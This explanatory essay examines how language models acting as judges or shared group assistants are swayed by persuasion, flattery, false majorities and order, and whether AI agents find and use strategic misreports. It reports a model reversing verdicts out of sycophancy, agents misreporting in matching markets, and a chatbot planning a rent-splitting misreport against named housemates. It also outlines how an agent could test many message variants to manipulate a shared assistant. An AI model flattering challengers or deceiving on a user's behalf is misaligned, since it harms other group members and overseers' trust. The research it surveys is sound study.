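Ana can argue for Thai food instead of saying how much she wants it, for example by writing that the Thai place is quiet and has a garden. Her message may sway the assistant because it contains relevant facts, but also because it is longer or better written than Ben's case for sushi, or because the assistant reads it last. Most people would want a shared assistant to respond to relevant facts, and hardly anyone would want the length or position of a message to matter. Style is harder to classify, since clear writing also makes a good reason easier to understand.

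In several experiments, a model made a decision after receiving arguments from parties who wanted a particular outcome. None involved friends with different tastes, but one came fairly close by using questions on which experts disagree.

### Two advocates and fifteen split decisions

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had models decide 15 real cases from higher courts in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, with instructions to be convincing but faithful to the facts. Other models, acting as judges, read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, then named a winner. There were 20 model judges, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately.

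Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each would win about half the time if the judge ignored the arguments. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as |m₁ − m₂| / 2n, where one advocate wins m₁ of n trials against another and loses m₂. A result of 75 wins and 25 losses gives 0.25.

All 20 judges were persuadable. Averaged over every pairing of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of trials, depending on the judge. The lower figures are slightly inflated because the measure counts departures from an even split in either direction. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge choosing at random would still appear to favour one advocate by 54% to 46%. The widest gap was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o as advocates. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, the stronger advocate won 67% of trials with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 72% with GPT-5.1, 73% with Claude Sonnet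 4.5 and 90% with a DeepSeek model. Skilled requesters had a much smaller advantage in the $100 tournament, but the holder there could turn everybody down, which a judge can't do.

The large commercial models significantly favoured one party in 11 to 13 of the 15 cases, whoever argued for it. Advocacy probably mattered most where a model had no firm view, as an assistant would when friends' wishes are evenly balanced. If two friends want different restaurants equally strongly and the better writer wins 73% of the time, that person gets their favourite at about nine of twelve monthly dinners instead of six.

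But judges also have statutes and precedents to go by, which don't depend on what the parties want, whereas an assistant choosing dinner has little to go by except the members' wishes. The cases had two parties rather than three, and both parties had the same word limit, which a group chat doesn't impose.

### Whether better reasons explain the advantage

A strong advocate may win by finding a point that its opponent missed, or by presenting the same points better. To separate these possibilities, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. If weak advocates lost only because they overlooked good points, the summary should have closed the gap between weak and strong advocates. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant for any of them.

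They also had an advocate argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy seeing the summary. The informed copy of GPT-4o won 56% to 68% of trials, depending on which of four judges decided, so good reasons evidently helped. But with the same judges, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 72% to 90% of trials. Style may not explain the whole difference, since a stronger model may also reason better from the same points.

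Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100 of them, little better than chance. Both chose GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the model judges did. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The model judges may respond to qualities that these readers didn't value, but the two graduates agreed too little to be a good standard.

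### Plain explanations and persuasive ones

Clever rhetoric may not be the main problem. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that process images as well as text. Each model judged whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was correct. The researchers kept the answer the same and varied the explanation that came with it.

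The models acting as judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given. They rejected 29.7% when the answer came with an ordinary justification, and 29.9% when the explanation used one of 41 persuasion techniques. Three models, two of which were also judges, rated how rhetorical the explanations were, and across the 41 techniques these ratings did not correlate with how far the judges were misled. Threats were rated the most rhetorical and dense information the least, but they reduced rejections by similar amounts (15.2 and 14.4 percentage points in one version of the test).

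The models also rejected fewer correct answers when these came with a plain justification (12.6% instead of 23.3%). On average, explanations made the models more willing to accept any answer, without clearly changing how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. However, empty explanations made them slightly stricter, and explanations taken from a different question made them much stricter. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, but explanations misled Luna on a second set of images.

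These judges assessed one answer at a time, and the image showed whether it was right. Friends' wishes, however, compete with each other. If an assistant gave extra weight to every wish that came with a reason, and three friends all gave reasons, none would gain an advantage over the others. But if Ana explains her wish and Chloe just writes "pizza, I suppose", Ana could gain an advantage even from a dull explanation.

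### Flattery, pity and claimed authority

Some appeals contain no reasons. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to mark incorrect solutions to maths problems on a scale from 0 to 5, then added sentences that had no bearing on the mathematics. Some flattered the marker, asked for pity, stressed the writer's effort, or claimed that an expert or a majority approved of the solution. Others claimed that the marker had approved similar work before, or suggested that a marker devoted to logic would agree.

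The paper gives detailed results for four of the models on six sets of problems, or 24 cases for each kind of appeal. Its averages cover only the cases in which the score rose. The last column of the table, calculated from the same results, also includes the cases in which it fell.

| Appeal | Cases in which the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
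| Consistency with past marking | 22 | 3.6% | +3.2% |
| Reward for effort | 23 | 2.3% | +2.2% |
| The marker's own role | 20 | 2.3% | +1.8% |
| Expert approval | 18 | 2.5% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | 1.2% | +0.4% |
| Majority approval | 11 | 1.4% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | 0.9% | −1.0% |

The most effective appeal added only about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. Claims of expert approval raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's marks by 3% to 6% but lowered GPT-4o's marks on five of the six sets. Claims of majority approval lowered GPT-4o's marks on all six.

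Small effects can still change a close decision. Hwang and colleagues had one model compare pairs of solutions and added a persuasive appeal to the same side's solution each time. An appeal that claimed consistency raised that side's share of wins from 36% to 42%. The other side's share barely changed, and ties fell from 23% to 17.5%, so on balance the appeal turned ties into wins. Combining two kinds of appeal worked better than one, and the most effective pair raised scores by 6% to 11%.

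Larger models were not reliably more resistant to persuasion. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was swayed more often than the 8-billion version, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o mini. Telling one model to ignore attempts at persuasion weakened some appeals, including those to consistency, but not those based on effort or the marker's role. Asking it to reason step by step tended to make it easier to sway, because the persuasive language carried over into its reasoning. Cai and colleagues had more success telling models to judge conservatively. On average, the models then rejected wrong answers more often, though one improved greatly and another got slightly worse.

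A marker can ignore an expert's approval because they can check the mathematics themselves, but when a group is choosing a restaurant, an endorsement may be the best evidence available. If Ana says that a food critic loved the Thai place, her claim, if true, is relevant to how much the others will enjoy it. An assistant with web access could look for the review, but it would be harder to check a claim that Ana herself knows about food.

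### Number of opponents, length and order

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied a model that answers a question after reading the opinions of five others. Some of the five had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer, and the rest tried to answer correctly.

One or two opponents out of five made little difference to the accuracy of the more capable models, but three lowered it substantially. On humanities questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 66% without opponents, 64% with two, 52% with three and 23% with five. However, the prompt told the model to base its answer on the other responses, so it followed the majority partly because it was instructed to.

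Following the majority is a mistake only when the majority is wrong about a fact. If three of five friends want Thai food, an assistant should take their number into account. But a false majority is still a risk in a group chat. Ana could write that Chloe would prefer Thai too, and the assistant might count two people in favour even if Chloe has said nothing.

Ko and colleagues used larger models to stand in for more expert opponents. With three opponents, a small Qwen model's accuracy on exam questions fell from 30% to 23% when a model twice the size wrote the opposing arguments. With one opponent, it fell only from 39% to 38%. These opponents didn't have to claim any expertise, so the effect came from what they wrote. In several tasks, Qwen opponents also misled Qwen models more than GPT-4o did. If this holds more generally, group members might do best to draft their messages with the same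 kind of model as the shared assistant.

Three opponents who presented themselves as credible experts, or who used formal logic, did more harm to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on exam questions than three neutral opponents did, but no more harm to the 7-billion version. Emotional language also affected the larger model, mainly on questions whose text left the answer open.

Longer arguments helped a lone opponent in some tasks. The opponent wrote either one sentence (roughly 50 words) or three paragraphs (roughly 250 words), while the others kept to one sentence. The longer version lowered the larger Qwen model's accuracy by about 10 percentage points on questions whose answer was stated in the text, but by less than 2 points on exam questions. Three paragraphs contain more claims than one sentence, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

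Suttle and Lillis kept the maximum length fixed and counted the separate points each advocate made. The Qwen judges favoured the advocate who made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. Padding a message with extra reasons may therefore help a member with one assistant and hurt them with another.

They also repeated trials with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. This changed the verdict in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual verdict 92% of the time. Two such runs would disagree in 8% to 15% of trials, which could explain all of its 11%. Claude gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so order probably did affect its verdicts.

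Being read last was not a reliable advantage in itself. Five judges significantly favoured the party they read about second, three favoured the first, and the other twelve did not clearly favour either. But the advocates wrote without seeing each other's arguments. The last person to write in a group chat can answer everyone else's arguments, which may well matter more than position.

### Objecting after the assistant has chosen

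Ana can also wait until the assistant has named the pizzeria and then object. Suttle and Lillis tested something similar. They had each judge decide without arguments, then showed it GPT-5.1's case for the losing side. One version did this in a new conversation, and the other kept the judge's earlier verdict in the conversation. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

| Judge | Starting afresh | Seeing its earlier verdict |
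|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat version) | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano (lowest setting) | 82% | 77% |

Claude was far more likely to give way when someone challenged its verdict than when it only read the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. They found that hearing both sides largely removes the problem, because there is no single user to agree with. An assistant in a group chat would lose that protection if only Ana replied to its choice, or if members spoke to it privately. Asking Ben and Chloe before changing the plan could restore some of that protection.

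GPT-5 nano readily accepted a one-sided argument, which suggests that it couldn't distinguish the better of two arguments. That would explain why the stronger of two competing advocates won only 63% of trials, a result that had made the model look like the most independent judge. A company that tested its assistant only with competing arguments might mistake the same weakness for impartiality.

### Is it fair to reward good arguments?

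Courts have long held that a decision-maker must hear both sides. Suttle and Lillis point out that a hearing means little unless the arguments can change the result. In classical times the principle also had a practical purpose, because a judge who has heard everyone is more likely to decide correctly. Friends have similar reasons to want an assistant to hear about someone's bad knee before it plans a hike, or about the Thai restaurant's garden before it rules the restaurant out.

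The objection is that equal members don't argue equally well. A weak advocate may lose someone a single court case, but among friends who decide something every Friday, the same person could lose every time. Suttle and Lillis regard how much persuadability is too much as a political question, since it depends on how a society expects to treat less able people. The same concern applies to money. In FairFund-Bench, people who told their story well received more for the same need.

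Help from AI could narrow or widen the gap. A member who struggles with English could ask a chatbot to put their reasons clearly, and if all three friends used the same model, none would have much advantage in style. But someone with access to a better model might gain a great deal. The advocates in the court cases were all language models, so the results are direct evidence of how much the choice of model can matter, but they don't show how a model's arguments would fare against a person's own. A member's AI agent could also plan a misreport as well as polish honest reasons.

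The present evidence favours the objection. All 20 judges favoured stronger advocates to some degree, and Suttle and Lillis didn't assess whether the arguments led to better decisions. Responding to argument is also harder to justify when choosing a restaurant than when deciding a legal case. A legal argument bears directly on which party should win, whereas a fact about a restaurant matters only as far as it changes how much the members would enjoy eating there.

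In the earlier example, Chloe liked Thai more after hearing about the garden, but it still finished one point behind pizza. An assistant that found Ana's description of the garden convincing might choose Thai anyway. It would do better to tell Ben and Chloe about the garden and ask whether that changes what they want. Ana could still win them over by writing well, but they know her, can reply and are the best judges of their own tastes. Asking the others doesn't help when a reason, like the bad knee, concerns only the person who gives it. The assistant must then decide for itself whether to believe the claim.

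## Whether AI agents find and use profitable misreports for a member

Ana doesn't have to plan her misreport herself. She could paste the group's messages into a private chatbot and ask how to get Thai food, or let an AI agent (a language model that acts on somebody's behalf) write to the shared assistant for her. The agent would have to be able to find a lie that works and be willing to use it.

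### Difficulty as protection

A rule that rewards lies can still be safe in practice if the lies are hard to find. Walsh (2010) recounts in *Where are the hard manipulation problems?* that Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed this defence in 1989. They suggested that people who can't work out a successful lie have little choice but to report their true preferences. Instant-runoff voting, for example, repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices until one remains. Finding a false ranking that helps is NP-hard under this rule, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

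Manipulation may still be easy in ordinary cases, as Walsh points out, and computational difficulty protects against it only when there are many options. A voter can rank twenty restaurants in about 2.4 quintillion ways. With a small, fixed number of options, however, one voter has few false ballots to try, and *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) concludes that manipulation by a single voter can't be computationally hard in that case.

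To limit misreporting, small groups have relied on people not knowing the rule, not thinking of the lie or not bothering with the arithmetic. In Puppe and Rollmann's budget experiment, nobody worked out that they could propose 35, 35 and 30 to get 20, 20 and 60. A program could find this misreport in a fraction of a second by testing all 231 ways of dividing 100 into three parts in steps of five.

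*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) justifies relying on computational hardness to prevent manipulation by assuming that the manipulators would be software agents with no human intuition and no ability to solve NP-hard problems. That justification is weaker now because language models, though they can't solve such problems quickly either, can suggest plausible lies and write a program to test them.

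### A voting benchmark that still lacks model results

The most direct test would give a model a voter's true ranking, the other ballots and the voting rule, and check whether it finds a ballot that helps the voter. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents the design of such a benchmark and some baselines, but no results for language models, so it can't yet show which models manipulate, under which rules or in response to which prompts.

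The benchmark relies on an oracle, a program that tries every ballot the voter could submit. Suppose the three friends each rank the restaurants, the one with the most first-place votes wins, and ties go to sushi. If everyone is honest, each restaurant gets one vote and sushi wins, which is the worst result for Ana. The oracle would try her six possible rankings. Sushi wins with the four that start with Thai or sushi, and pizza wins with the two that start with pizza. So two of her six ballots help her, and none can get her Thai.

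The 600 elections each have five voters and three to five options. The voter can gain by misreporting in half of them, and in the rest no misreport beats the honest ballot. This split distinguishes models that find a profitable lie from those that miss it, tell a useless lie instead, or lie when there is nothing to gain. The last category includes any ballot that differs from the honest one, even by a harmless swap of second and third place.

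Even a voter who fills in ballots at random finds a profitable lie in 22% of the elections that have one. The next table gives this rate for each voting rule and shows how much higher the winner is in the voter's true ranking, in places, when the voter uses the best lie.

| Rule | Random ballots that help | Average gain from the best lie |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (most first choices) | 27% | 1.3 places |
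| Borda (points by rank) | 13% | 1.3 places |
| Approval | 19% | 1.1 places |
| Instant runoff | 30% | 1.3 places |
| Copeland (most one-on-one wins) | 22% | 1.25 places |

A model that scored 25% under instant runoff would therefore do worse than chance. But random voting isn't a useful strategy. It improves the result by only 0.05 places on average, because many random ballots make the result worse.

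Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues plan to test four models with four prompts. One asks for a vote that follows the true preferences, another asks for the best possible winner, a third adds a reminder that honest voting matters, and the last casts the model as an expert in voting theory. Comparing the results across prompts would show how far a model's behaviour depends on what its user asks for. But the planned limit of 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) per answer leaves little space for reasoning, so a poor score wouldn't show that an agent with a higher limit would fail. An agent that can run code could copy the oracle's method and check at most 120 rankings.

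The oracle needs to know the rule and everyone else's ballots. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate eight voting methods under six kinds of partial information about the other votes, in elections with 5 to 21 voters. Many networks learned to exploit the Borda rule. They had trouble manipulating instant runoff, although a manipulator with full information could have gained a good deal. The most resistant methods were Minimax and Split Cycle, two versions of pairwise majority that differ in how they resolve cycles.

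These were small networks trained for one task, not language models, but the results suggest that hiding the other members' wishes from a manipulator can protect a group even when the manipulator has plenty of computing power. A group using a shared thread lacks that protection because its members can read each other's wishes.

### Agents that apply for places

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, observed language models deciding whether to misreport. In each trial, five agents applied for five places on behalf of job seekers, pupils or parents. All five ran on either Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off. Each agent knew everyone's preferences and submitted a ranking, and a fixed procedure then assigned the places. The outcomes don't carry over directly to friends choosing a restaurant, because each applicant gets a separate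 place while the friends have to share a restaurant, but the decision whether to submit a true ranking is the same.

Under deferred acceptance, a school holds its best applicant provisionally and can replace them later, so an applicant loses nothing by ranking their favourite first. Under the Boston procedure, each acceptance is final, so an applicant rejected by a popular school may find their second choice already full. Such an applicant can do better by ranking a realistic school first.

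Hoshino and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses. They expected more honest rankings under strategy-proof procedures, and mostly found them. Nearly all rankings were honest under deferred acceptance and under random serial dictatorship, where applicants choose in a random order, but far fewer were honest under the Boston procedure.

Top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect swap their priorities at different schools, was the exception. It is strategy-proof, but Gemini's honesty rate was mostly between 70% and 90%. Gemini was usually more honest under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, a variant that gets some applicants better places but isn't strategy-proof. GPT showed the opposite pattern.

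The agents were more honest than people under both procedures, contrary to another prediction that they would be less honest under the efficiency-adjusted variant because they would spot its weaknesses. In two markets that researchers had also used with human participants, the agents were honest 87% of the time under that variant and the people about 70%. Under ordinary deferred acceptance, the figures were 95% and about 55%. Unlike people, the agents were more honest under ordinary deferred acceptance, which gave them no reason to lie.

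An exploratory analysis outside the registered plan compared the place each misreporting agent got with the place it would have had if everyone had been honest. Under the Boston procedure, agents that misreported often got a better place. Under the efficiency-adjusted variant, they often got a worse one, even in markets where a successful lie existed. This comparison changes all five rankings at once, so some of the gains and losses may come from the other agents' lies. A cleaner test would change one ranking at a time, as the voting oracle does.

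The agents seem to have managed the simple lie but not the complicated one. They may also have relied on memory, since their reasoning sometimes mentioned a procedure's name or its best strategy when the prompt had mentioned neither. Economists have written a great deal about deferred acceptance, which an agent can draw on, but it can't recall in the same way how a particular chat assistant weighs "I'd rather not" against "I can't stand it".

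Agents, especially those running on GPT, also misreported more often in the job market version of the problem than in the school and nursery versions, although only the wording differed. An agent might therefore misreport more often in a budget meeting than when helping friends plan a dinner.

### A chatbot's plan for dividing the rent

The agents in the matching study decided for themselves whether to lie, whereas Verma and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *When AI Democratizes Exploitation*, openly asked a chatbot for a way to cheat on Spliddit. Housemates tell this website how much each room is worth to them, and it assigns the rooms and sets the rents so that nobody would prefer another room at its price. Among the divisions that meet this condition, it picks the one that makes the smallest surplus (the value of a person's room minus its rent) as large as possible.

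Spliddit's designers had assumed that manipulation was rare because users don't know the details of the algorithm. Verma and Unnikrishnan tested this assumption with a single request to Claude Opus 4.1. In the request, five people, A to E, share a flat that costs $36, and A can cooperate with B and C. They asked Claude to explain the algorithm and provide false values that would keep D and E out of the three best rooms. According to the paper, Claude did both.

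When the researchers entered false values in Spliddit's demonstration page, A, B and C got the three best rooms, as planned, but this did not make them better off. The next table gives each person's surplus in dollars in this and three other scenarios, calculated from the honest values in the paper.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
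| A, B and C shut out D and E | 0.80 | −0.20 | −1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D and E retaliate | 1.40 | −0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.60 |
| The others subsidise E | 1.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 | 3.00 |
| D and E try to cut their rent | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 | −3.00 |

In the first plot, A gained nothing, B and C lost money, and the two intended victims were exactly as well off as before, because they got worse rooms but paid correspondingly less. In the last scenario, D and E reduced their rents to $7 each but ended up in rooms worth $6 and $4 to them, and the three honest housemates gained instead. Only the plan to subsidise E clearly helped the person it was meant to help.

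C had a better lie available, one that didn't need anyone else's help. If everyone is honest, C gets room 2, which she values at $10, for $9.20. If she had lowered her stated value for room 2 to $9.50 and raised her stated value for room 5 from $4 to $4.50, she would still have got room 2 under Spliddit's rule, but for $8.80, and each of the others would have paid 10 cents more. To find this lie safely, C would need to know roughly what the others had entered.

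Verma and Unnikrishnan argue that language models have removed the protection that complexity used to give such systems. Their scenarios support the narrower conclusion that at least one model in 2025 would plan a misreport against named housemates, and that a person with no knowledge of the algorithm could get usable numbers from it. The paper quotes only one request and doesn't report how often such requests fail or how well people do without a chatbot. The first plan would have looked like a success to a user who considered only the rooms, so a chatbot can also lead people to misreport in ways that cost them money.

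### Shading the truth when nobody asks for it

A member may ask an agent to speak for them without mentioning manipulation. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case using Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. The test gave a language model a number between 0 and 1, and the model sent one message to a receiver who wanted to know the number. The model's payoff was highest if the receiver settled on a number slightly above the true one.

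The models stated the true number plus the amount by which their goal required the receiver to overshoot, whereas the theory predicts broad ranges. On the 0-to-10 scale of the earlier example, an agent whose user has a wish of strength 5 and wants one point more would write 6. Stressing honesty or payoff in the prompt made almost no difference.

The models gained nothing by exaggerating in this benchmark, because the receiver was a statistical program that learned the pattern and subtracted the excess. An assistant that treated the 6 as accurate would give the user exactly the extra weight she wanted. The models may not have been lying, though, since a bare "6" could be either a false claim about the wish or a request for the assistant to act as if the wish were a 6.

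Hasani Balyani and colleagues used further prompts to test whether the models could be strategically vague. When told how many ranges the theory allows, the four models with reasoning modes often stated a correct range. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20% to 64%. The four older models almost never did. The registered design covered 12,000 messages, all from the older models. The researchers added the reasoning models and the hints later, bringing the total to 39,569 messages.

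A correct answer after a hint doesn't prove that a model can work out the strategy, since the formula is well known and probably appears in its training data. When the hint gave an impossible number of ranges, Gemini stated the right ones instead in 9% to 35% of messages, while the other models hardly ever did.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the models could be vague but were not inclined to be vague unprompted. They add that vagueness would not have been profitable. With the largest conflict of interest they tested, a sender that used ranges would have lost more than three times as much as one whose messages revealed the number. A model that avoids an unprofitable tactic may still use it where it is profitable, so the result is little evidence of whether an agent would mislead a credulous assistant.

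### An agent that writes to another model

An agent's willingness to misreport seems to depend heavily on the request. Claude planned a misreport when a user asked for one. GPT and Gemini often misreported under the Boston procedure but rarely under deferred acceptance. None of the four papers covers an agent that writes free text to a language model without knowing the model's rule for combining wishes, as Ana's agent would.

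An agent's ignorance of the rule would give the group only limited protection. The agent could easily work out that an invented allergy works under all three common rules. It can also experiment. If honest wording gets Ana her favourite in a third of trials and a better wording gets it in half, her agent would need about 140 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing ten alternatives against the honest message would take some 1,500 runs. Hardly anyone would do that by hand for a dinner, but an agent could do it easily if it had access to the same model and knew what the others had written. If the shared assistant has different instructions or remembers earlier conversations, the message that did best in trials may not work.

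An agent could also weaken the restraint that friends have shown. Ana might be uncomfortable typing that she can't stand pizza, yet approve a draft that contains the phrase, or never read what her agent sent. She would then have misreported without quite deciding to. But an agent that refuses to invent allergies could make a group more honest. One that understands a strategy-proof rule could also stop its user from lying pointlessly, as many people do under the median.

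Researchers could test whether an agent finds and uses profitable misreports by giving it a member's true ratings and varying the request, from "tell them what I'd like" to "get me Thai" and "do whatever it takes". The other members' messages would stay the same. The researchers couldn't list every message the agent might send, but they could compare the outcome of its message with that of an honest one and check each claim against the ratings and facts they had assigned. They would need to count true arguments separately from false claims.

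## Letting the model read the wishes and a fixed rule decide

An AI agent that writes for Ana has to guess how the assistant will respond to her words. The group can make part of that response predictable by splitting the assistant's job in two. A language model reads each member's message and turns it into ratings, a ranking, or an ideal number such as a price. An ordinary program then applies a rule the group has agreed on and published, such as picking the option with the highest total or taking the median.

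### Which tactics the split stops

With a fixed rule, the model no longer decides whom to favour. The models in Du's audit followed the highest total in some cases and least misery in others, and sometimes changed their answer when the prompt stayed the same. A program that adds up numbers applies the same rule every time and gets the same total from the same numbers, regardless of the order of the messages. A rating scale also restores the upper limit that free text lacks, so Ben can't get his way by pleading passionately for sushi.

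Ana's exaggeration still works under the highest-total rule if the model records her wishes as she states them. Publishing the rule even helps her, because she or her agent can calculate how low her rating for pizza has to be. The split therefore protects the group from exaggeration only as well as the chosen rule does. Gibbard's theorem still applies, because it covers the whole process from message to restaurant.

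Members can also try to influence the reading stage. Turning a message into a number from 0 to 10 is a kind of marking. In a study by Hwang and colleagues, models that marked maths solutions gave slightly higher scores when the text contained irrelevant appeals. The most effective appeal added about 3% on average, which would turn a 7 into a 7.2. That wouldn't overcome pizza's 4-point lead, but it could decide a near tie. Neither stage catches an invented allergy, because the program excludes whatever the model lists as a constraint.

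A designer can limit the damage by having the model read each member's messages separately. If Ana writes that Chloe would prefer Thai too, or adds an instruction to record a 10 for Thai from everybody, only Ana's own ratings can change. But some wishes depend on other people's. Jameson gives the example of a traveller who wants a tennis court only if a companion wants to play. A model that reads only her messages can record the condition but can't check whether it holds.

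The assistant can also show members the numbers it has recorded and let them correct them. This helps people who write badly or politely, such as the member who writes "I'd rather not, but okay" and means a 3. Ana could use the same step to change her 6 for pizza to a 0. But if the others can see the ratings, she has to exaggerate with a plain number under her own name instead of a dramatic sentence.

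### How well a model can read honest wishes

The design is useful only if the model's numbers reflect what people want. *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025) tested this with 781 people from Prolific, a website that pays people for short tasks such as surveys and puzzles. Each participant wrote a short paragraph about which tasks they liked and disliked, as if advising a friend who would choose for them. They then ranked 50 tasks that differed in content, length and pay. A language model read each paragraph and gave every task a utility.

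These utilities correlated strongly with the participants' own rankings. But the rankings were a poor measure, because people typically sorted their favourites and left most other tasks in the random order they first appeared in. The match was closer for participants who put more effort into sorting, which suggests that some of the apparent errors came from the rankings and not from the model.

Two days later, 704 of the participants returned for a second test. They chose among up to three tasks without knowing how the researchers had selected them. One task came from random serial dictatorship, which used people's own rankings. Another came from the Hylland-Zeckhauser procedure, which used the model's utilities. In this procedure, people spend equal budgets of artificial money on chances of getting each task. The third came from a simple game in which each person applied for one task and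 might lose it to someone else.

Participants tended to prefer the tasks assigned using the utilities or random serial dictatorship when many people wanted the same tasks, and the result of the application game when their tastes rarely overlapped, since the game then often gave them their first choice. The model's readings were evidently good enough to be useful. But the test doesn't show how often they were wrong, because the procedures differed both in how they assigned tasks and in where the preferences came from.

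The study also provides no evidence about dishonest text, because Rusak and colleagues promised a bonus for descriptions that fitted the participant's later ranking, which gave people a reason to be accurate. Ana has a reason to be inaccurate whenever a misleading description would get her Thai.

Having the model read wishes from text seems most worthwhile when there are many options. In a companion study, business students ranking 31 projects, one of which would become their coursework for the semester, also left their lists partly unsorted. Three friends choosing among fifty restaurants would probably leave theirs unsorted in part too. With only three restaurants, each friend could type a number for each one, nine in total, and the model wouldn't need to read anything.

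### Giving everyone the same scale

Rusak and colleagues obtained the utilities by having the model evaluate each task with a lottery. In the textbook version of this method, a person's best option scores 10 and their worst scores 0. Pizza scores 6 for Ana if she is indifferent between getting it for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of Thai and a 40% chance of sushi.

On this scale, everyone's ratings run from 0 to 10. Ben's ratings of 2, 7 and 10 become 0, 6.25 and 10, and Chloe's 5, 8 and 4 become 2.5, 10 and 0. Pizza now leads Thai by 22.25 to 12.5. If Ana falsely claims to hate pizza, it still wins by 16.25 to 12.5.

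The common scale doesn't always stop exaggeration from working. If Chloe liked Thai nearly as much as pizza and rated it 8 on the new scale, Thai would have 18 points, and Ana's lie would work again. The scale is also unfair because it gives Chloe, who would be fairly content anywhere, as much influence as Ana, who would have a miserable evening at the sushi place.

### The median and a dinner budget

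Some questions allow a strategy-proof rule. Suppose the friends are planning a birthday dinner and the model reads their ideal prices per person as €20 for Ana, €30 for Ben and €60 for Chloe.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | €20 | €30 | €60 | €36.70 | €30 |
| Chloe claims €130 | €20 | €30 | €130 | €60 | €30 |

Under the mean, Chloe gets exactly the dinner she wants by claiming €130. Ana and Ben can respond by claiming €0. If the form accepts amounts from €0 to €130, the mean then settles at €43.30, and nobody can get a result they prefer by changing only their own claim. With a maximum of €100, it settles at €33.30. The form's maximum therefore affects the price of the dinner, although it has nothing to do with what anyone wants.

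Under the median rule, Chloe can't raise the price. The median stays at €30 if she claims any amount above that, and claiming less can only move the price further from the €60 she wants. Ana can't lower the price for the same reason, and Ben already gets the price he wants.

The median also changes how members want the model to read their messages. Chloe gains nothing by pleading, because every reading above €30 gives the same result. Ben wants the model to understand him correctly, since a reading of €40 would make the dinner cost €40. As long as a message affects only its writer's own number, an accurate reading serves the writer best. If the model habitually misreads Ben, he might still have to word his message to compensate, but he has no reason to deceive a model that reads him well.

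### When the median stops being safe

The standard reference for strategy-proof rules of this kind is a 1980 paper by the economist Hervé Moulin. The median needs single-peaked preferences to be strategy-proof. Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes* that this condition depends only on the order of the options along a line, not on the distances between them. Chloe, whose ideal is €60, meets it if she likes €50 better than €40 and €40 better than €30.

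Chloe might instead want a special restaurant at €60 or, failing that, a cheap noodle bar at €20, and see no point in an ordinary place at €30. If she answers honestly, the group pays €30, her least favourite of these prices. If she claims €10, the middle number becomes Ana's €20, which Chloe prefers. The assistant could ask her about this, but it couldn't verify her answer either.

When a group has an even number of members, the rule needs a tie-break. The obvious one, averaging the two middle numbers, lets a member gain by exaggerating. If four people want to pay €20, €30, €40 and €60, the result is €35, but the person who wants €40 can claim €50 and get exactly €40. Always taking the lower of the two middle numbers prevents this.

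Behrens and colleagues point out that the same argument protects fixed positions in the sorted list other than the middle. The friends could agree to pay the lowest of the three ideal prices, which would be €20. Chloe couldn't raise it, and Ana would have no reason to lower it. This rule may suit friends with unequal incomes better, because nobody has to admit that they can't afford more.

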